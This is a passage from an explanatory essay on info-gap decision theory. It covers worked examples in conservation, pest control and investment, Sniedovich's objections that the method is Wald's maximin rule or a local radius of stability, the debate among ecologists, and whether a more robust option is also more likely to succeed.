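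If the farmers can accept a 5 percent chance of a failed harvest, traditional farming has unlimited robustness because its failure rate is assumed to be known exactly. If they need a smaller chance, traditional farming has no robustness, and only the new methods have any. The ranking therefore changes at exactly 5 percent. A changing climate would make the traditional failure rate uncertain too, and the cutoff would then be less sharp.

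*Innovation Dilemmas* (Ben-Haim, 2024) describes a similar choice in water supply. New technologies are predicted to provide cheaper water, but people may use more water as a result, and future policies may change demand in unexpected ways. An error about demand could therefore matter as much as an error about the technology.

Technion's *Ecological and Environmental Economics* summarises a 2012 study by Chisholm and Wintle on whether to conserve native vegetation or plant an exotic timber plantation when the prices of carbon and water are uncertain. If both prices are equally uncertain in relative terms, conservation is more robust for strict financial requirements and the plantation for looser ones. This differs from the usual innovation dilemma because the new option, the plantation, is more robust when the requirement is loose. If the carbon price is much more uncertain than the water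 price, conservation is the more robust investment. Chisholm and Wintle warn that the choice of uncertainty model can change the result.

Greater uncertainty does not always change how options rank. In a study of water management along the Kuiseb River in Namibia, also summarised by Technion, greater uncertainty about floods worsened the results but had little effect on how the strategies compared.

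Many other applications use robustness to adjust a single plan, particularly in energy systems. In *Robust Operation of Distribution Networks*, Xiong, Boskos and colleagues (2026) consider the operator of a local electricity network who doesn't know exactly how much power renewable sources will generate or how much customers will use. Their method is designed to improve the trade-off between economic performance and robustness to forecast errors. It allows for larger errors in one direction than the other and uses a confidence level to set how the range of possible errors widens.

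The network operator's calculation adjusts the settings of one plan, and all the settings face the same uncertainty about supply and demand. It does not compare a new option with a familiar one. Studies like this show that engineers find the robustness function useful, but not that it resolves innovation dilemmas. The same is true of Ben-Haim's 2026 work on intelligence analysis.

### Checking the advice against later events

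None of the main studies above tested its recommendation against what happened afterwards. When Regan and colleagues wrote the rhino study, they already knew that captive breeding had failed to increase the population and that capturing wild animals had harmed some of the remaining groups, so the study did not predict these outcomes. Nobody knows whether a new reserve would have done better.

Regan and colleagues list several possible reasons for the failure besides wrong estimates. The original analysis may have left out a relevant cause of decline, or treated causes as separate when several were at work together. The estimates may also have been correct and the rhinos unlucky. On the illustrative figures, captive breeding had about an 80 percent chance of failing.

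For one-off choices like this, the outcome of the rejected option usually remains unknown. In the apple moth case, too, what happened after officials gave up eradication can't show how a full attempt would have ended. Even the outcome of the chosen option is weak evidence about whether the choice was sound, because the more robust option can fail if the error is larger than it tolerates, and the less robust one can succeed if the estimates happen to be good.

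Repeated decisions would allow a better test. A network operator could plan some days by robustness and others by best estimates, then compare how often each method met the same requirement. For innovation dilemmas, researchers would need many past choices between new and familiar options. They would have to use only the estimates available at the time and set the error units and requirements before looking at the results.

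## Objections to info-gap robustness and the replies

### Is it minimax under another name?

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule for decisions with unknown probabilities, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The rule is called maximin when outcomes are gains and minimax when they are losses. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, illustrates it with four sealed envelopes, each marked with the amounts it might hold. One may hold as little as $2 or as much as $500 million, and another holds either $201 or $202. The maximin choice is the envelope with $201 or $202, because no other guarantees as much.

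Ben-Haim's 2006 book calls info-gap theory "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich points out that neither edition of the book mentions Wald's rule, and argues:

1. A special case of Wald's rule is not radically different from existing theories.
2. Choosing the most robust option is a special case of Wald's rule.
3. So info-gap theory is not radically different from existing theories.

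To prove the second premise, Sniedovich treats the choice as a game against nature. The decision maker picks an option and a horizon h, and nature then picks the worst possibility in U(h). The decision maker receives h if the resulting loss is within Lc, and nothing otherwise. The decision maker therefore receives h only when every possibility in U(h) meets the requirement, so the best choice is the option with the greatest robustness, with h equal to that robustness.

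For example, these are some of the pairs in the apple moth case, with a critical loss of $2 billion:

| Option | h | Greatest loss ($ billion) | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Do nothing | 5 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Intervene | 2.47 | 2.0 | 2.47 |
| Intervene | 3 | 2.29 | 0 |

The best pair is doing nothing with a horizon of 4.5, which matches the info-gap ranking.

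Ben-Haim has often replied that an info-gap model has no worst case. This doesn't affect the proof, which needs a worst case only within each set U(h). The robustness function needs one there too. He also replies that minimax and robust satisficing can give different advice. He says a minimax analyst has to know how large the error could be, while a robust satisficer has to know what loss is acceptable.

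Suppose a minimax analyst knows that the horizon in the moth case is 3. The greatest loss is then $2.29 billion for intervening and $1.7 billion for doing nothing, so minimax recommends doing nothing. A robust satisficer who needs to keep the loss to $1.2 billion can accept that the horizon may be as large as 3 and still prefer to intervene, because intervention has a robustness of 1.02 and doing nothing has a robustness of 0.5.

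Both sides are right, because minimax over one fixed set and the info-gap rule are both forms of Wald's idea but can lead to different choices. Sniedovich's proof refutes the claim that info-gap is radically new, but it doesn't show that the advice is bad. Sniedovich acknowledges this in the 2007 paper by attributing the flaw to the use of a single estimate rather than to maximin.

Robustness also treats every loss above the limit alike. In the example, at a horizon of 3, intervention could exceed the $1.2 billion limit by $1.09 billion, while doing nothing could exceed it by only $0.5 billion. Ignoring this difference makes sense if any loss above the limit would be ruinous, but a policy maker who cares how badly a policy misses its target has a reason to look at the minimax figures as well.

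In *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, Matthias Troffaes and John Paul Gosling later gave conditions under which the two rules agree. They use imprecise probability theory, which represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For each horizon h, they take all the distributions that are confined to U(h). A version of Wald's rule called Γ-minimax then picks the option whose greatest expected loss over those distributions is smallest. They prove that the info-gap rule picks the same option if the critical loss equals the lowest loss that any option can guarantee at that horizon, and if that guaranteed loss is rising with h.

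In the moth case, the lowest maximum loss that either policy can guarantee at a horizon of 3 is $1.7 billion. If that is the critical loss, both rules recommend doing nothing. For a critical loss of $1.2 billion, the matching horizon is 1.02. At that horizon, intervention guarantees a loss of at most $1.2 billion, compared with $1.3 billion for doing nothing, so both rules recommend intervening. Ben-Haim's disagreement between the rules arises only when someone sets the horizon and the critical loss separately. In practice, the choice between the rules depends largely on which of the two numbers the decision maker can supply.

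The conditions matter because info-gap analysis and minimax can each rank two options equally when the other does not. Suppose the greatest losses of two options both jump from below 3 to above 3 when the horizon of uncertainty h passes 1, and one option's greatest loss is always lower by 1. At a critical loss of 3, both have a robustness of 1, so info-gap analysis ranks them equally, although one is plainly better. If instead one option causes no loss up to a horizon of 1 and another causes none up to 2, minimax at a horizon of 1 ranks them equally, while info-gap analysis ranks the second higher.

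Troffaes and Gosling also prove, under similar conditions, that every info-gap choice is maximal, meaning no other option has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. This is fairly weak support for the info-gap choice. In their example, border inspectors decide how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250. For a critical cost of 3 million units, the info-gap choice is to test ten, but every number from one to ten is maximal at the same horizon.

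### Does it test only the neighbourhood of a guess?

Sniedovich's more serious objection concerns the best estimate:

1. Under severe uncertainty, the best estimate may be far from the truth.
2. Robustness depends only on what happens in a neighbourhood of the estimate.
3. The neighbourhood of a poor estimate is a poor guide to what happens elsewhere.
4. So robustness is a poor guide under severe uncertainty.

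Sniedovich supports the second premise with a theorem that the greatest robustness among the options does not depend on the size of the space of possibilities, provided that the space contains the tested neighbourhood and a little more. This is because the calculation stops at the nearest failure. At a critical loss of $1.2 billion, for instance, the robustness of intervening against the moth covers losses from $0.08 billion to $1.2 billion. It is 1.02 whether a failed programme could cost at most $2 billion or as much as $200 billion.

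Info-gap robustness is a measure of local robustness. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, Sniedovich identifies it with the radius of stability, the size of the largest neighbourhood of an estimate within which a system still meets its requirement. Mathematicians have used that measure since about 1960.

The 2007 paper illustrates the problem with an investor who divides a budget of 1 between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. (In terms of losses, the loss is minus the return, and Lc is −10.) The horizon h limits the combined error in the two assets' values, measured as the straight-line distance between the estimated pair and the true pair. If the estimated values are 16 and 14 and the investor puts a share d in the first asset, then

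ĥ = [16d + 14(1 − d) − 10] / √[d² + (1 − d)²]

The numerator is the margin by which the estimated return exceeds the requirement, and the denominator is how fast the worst return falls as h grows. The most robust share is 3/5, with a robustness of 7.21. If both estimates are 20 instead, the most robust share is 1/2, with a robustness of 14.14. Sniedovich asks why an investor who thinks the estimates are poor should prefer one share to the other.

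With estimates of 20 and 20, a share of 3/5 still has a robustness of 13.87, so the investor loses very little by choosing it. Other estimates change the advice far more. With 11 and 19, the most robust share is only 1/10, even though this pair lies just 7.07 from the original estimates, within the neighbourhood where a share of 3/5 meets the required return. If 11 and 19 were the true values, that share would still return 14.2. Robustness therefore guarantees the required return within the neighbourhood, but not that the same share would remain the best choice.

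Sniedovich also points out that the neighbourhood is tiny compared with the whole space of possible values. This proves little when the space is unlimited, because any finite neighbourhood would be tiny by comparison, even one that allowed for very large errors.

The paper concludes that info-gap theory cannot rely on the neighbourhood of an estimate when uncertainty is severe, because the estimate is then too poor for its neighbourhood to be a good guide. If the estimate is good enough for its neighbourhood to matter, the uncertainty is not severe.

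Ben-Haim replied in 2012 that starting from a model does not make a theory local. Confidence is justified over a wide range of errors if the robustness is large, but only near the model if it is small, and the analyst has to judge which is the case. This is a fair answer to the charge that info-gap analysis considers only small errors. But to judge that the robustness is large, the analyst has to judge that errors beyond it are not a serious worry, and the robustness function does not help with that.

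Some estimates fall between good and bad. An engineer may be confident that the load on a beam is closer to 1,000 newtons per metre than to 10,000 without being able to give a probability distribution. Info-gap analysis seems reasonable in such cases, although calling the uncertainty severe would exaggerate it.

The objection is strongest when an option can fail at one distance from the estimate but work again farther away. Suppose engineers estimate that a floor has a natural frequency of 20 hertz. Machine A shakes dangerously only if the true frequency is between 25 and 26 hertz, while machine B does so at any frequency above 30. Machine A therefore has a robustness of 5 hertz and machine B has 10. Machine B is the better choice if the estimate is wrong by at most 8 hertz, but if the frequency could be anywhere up to 100, machine A is safe over far more of the range. This problem doesn't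 arise in the moth case, because a larger loss can never bring the policy back within the limit, but it can arise in climate models. Sprenger, in a 2011 paper that Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, warns that robustness functions can mislead when a system responds non-linearly.

#### The dispute among ecologists

Ecologists adopted info-gap theory early, and some later turned against it. Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info‐gap decision theory*, reviewed its use in ecology and advised against making it the default method under severe uncertainty. They were concerned about its sensitivity to the initial estimates, the local nature of the analysis, arbitrary choices in the error model, and ad hoc appeals to plausibility. They also found that applications dealt almost entirely with errors in parameters, and usually ignored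 dependence between parameters and errors in the model's structure.

The concern about plausibility applies to the engineer with the beam. Saying that the load is probably near the estimate makes the analysis more convincing, but it relies on a judgement of likelihood that info-gap theory was supposed to do without. Hayes and colleagues regard relying on such judgements as incompatible with the theory's core premise, in a passage that Sniedovich reproduces on the web page *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2008). They ask anyone using the method to explain why it should give useful answers in their case.

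On the same web page, Sniedovich replies to an early defence by Mark Burgman, a co-author of the rhino study. Burgman had argued that a manager must eventually settle on a plan, and then needs to know how far the facts can depart from the estimate before the plan fails. Sniedovich answers that ecologists were using info-gap theory to find robust plans under severe uncertainty, as the rhino study proposed, not to check plans they had already chosen.

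Burgman and Helen Regan, the rhino study's lead author, defended the theory again in a 2014 letter to the journal *Ecological Applications*. They argued that analysts often cannot guess a probability distribution reliably, and that it may be quicker to allow for larger and larger errors in a model and see whether the ranking of the options changes.

McCarthy (2014) quotes this argument in *Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions* and disagrees with it. McCarthy had published several info-gap studies but came to think the theory can handle less uncertainty than claimed. An analyst who cannot guess a distribution still has to choose a best estimate and decide how errors spread around it, which is much the same as choosing a median and a spread.

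McCarthy's example is a search for an invasive plant. If the manager misses the plant, dealing with it later takes an estimated 7 extra hours. At a horizon of uncertainty h = 1, this can rise to 8 hours if the analyst adds h to the estimate, or to 14 if the analyst multiplies it by 1 + h. The two models lead to different amounts of searching, and a manager who is truly ignorant has no basis for choosing between them.

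Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to Burgman and Regan*, answers the letter by arguing that info-gap theory had no gap to fill, because the radius of stability had filled it decades earlier. This argument works better against the claim that info-gap theory is new than against Burgman and Regan's practical point, because an old method can still be useful. McCarthy accepts that info-gap analysis helps in studying errors around an estimate and objects only to the claim that it solves the problem of severe uncertainty. That position seems the fairest conclusion to draw from the exchange.

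### Is the more robust option more likely to succeed?

Even a decision maker who trusts the best estimate might have a further doubt:

1. The decision maker wants the option with the best chance of meeting the requirement.
2. Robustness measures how large an error an option tolerates, not how likely such an error is.
3. So the more robust option may be less likely to meet the requirement.

Ben-Haim replies by appealing to the proxy property, which holds when the more robust option is also more likely to succeed. The decision maker can then choose the option with the best chance of success without knowing what that chance is.

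The simplest useful case takes three steps. First, measure each option's error in its own units:

Z = (true loss − estimated loss) / error unit

Second, note that an option succeeds when its true loss is at most Lc. Subtracting the estimated loss from both sides and dividing by the error unit turns this condition into

Z ≤ (Lc − estimated loss) / error unit

The right-hand side is ĥ if the requirement is no stricter than the estimate, so the chance of success is the probability that Z is at most ĥ. Third, suppose that Z has the same distribution for both options. Raising ĥ can't lower the probability that Z is at most ĥ, so the option with the higher ĥ is at least as likely to succeed.

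Ben-Haim proves a general version of this for linear models. The proof requires both options to have the same error distribution, but that distribution can be unknown. In the moth case, if both errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one error unit, intervening would have an 85 percent chance of keeping the loss to $1.2 billion, and doing nothing would have a 69 percent chance.

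A second theorem covers options that depend on the same unknown. If two beams carry the same unknown load, the stronger beam survives whenever the weaker one does, however likely each load is. But in most innovation dilemmas the new option has unknowns of its own, so this theorem rarely applies.

The property usually fails when an outcome has to stay between two limits. A central bank that moves inflation away from its upper limit brings it closer to the lower one, so Ben-Haim recommends deciding which kind of error matters more.

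Ben-Haim also appeals to evidence that foraging animals and investors in financial markets behave like robust satisficers. Competition should weed out bad bettors in both settings, which suggests that robust strategies are good bets. But the animals make similar choices repeatedly, and much of their environment is familiar, so their success is weak evidence that a robust strategy is a good bet for a single choice involving a new technology.

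#### When the new option has a heavier tail

The proof's weak point is its assumption that both errors follow the same distribution. Suppose the critical loss is 14. The familiar option has an estimated loss of 12 and an error unit of 1, so its robustness is 2. The new option has an estimated loss of 8 and an error unit of 2, so its robustness is 3. The new option is therefore the better choice under info-gap analysis.

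Suppose the familiar option's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit. The new option's errors follow a distribution with a heavier tail, such as Student's t with two degrees of freedom, so very large errors are more common.

| Option | ĥ | Chance of exceeding the critical loss |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2 | 2.3% |
| New | 3 | 4.8% |

The new option is more robust, but it is about twice as likely to fail.

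A new option may have a heavier tail. Ben-Haim himself says that an innovative technology may have a wider range of adverse surprises than a tried one. A larger error unit allows for some of this, but it stretches small and large errors in the same proportion. A unit based on a few years of trials will reflect ordinary errors but may miss rare disasters, which a long record would be more likely to contain. Errors can also lean in one direction, as they do for the unpolished drilled hole, and the estimates for a new product may come from its promoters, who have reasons to be optimistic.

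The analyst could enlarge the error unit to allow for these problems, but to decide by how much, they would need some idea of how likely the large errors are. Familiar options can also have heavy tails, especially when conditions change, so novelty makes the problem more likely but not certain.

A heavier tail on the new option, meaning a higher chance of large losses, is mainly a problem for advice to adopt that option. If info-gap analysis already favours the familiar option, the heavier tail only strengthens that conclusion.

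A heavier tail does not always reverse the advice to adopt the new option. In the moth case with a critical loss of $1.2 billion, giving intervention the same heavy-tailed distribution lowers its chance of success from 85 to 79 percent, still above the 69 percent for doing nothing. The tail matters less in this case because an error of only about one unit makes intervention fail, and errors of that size are common under either distribution.
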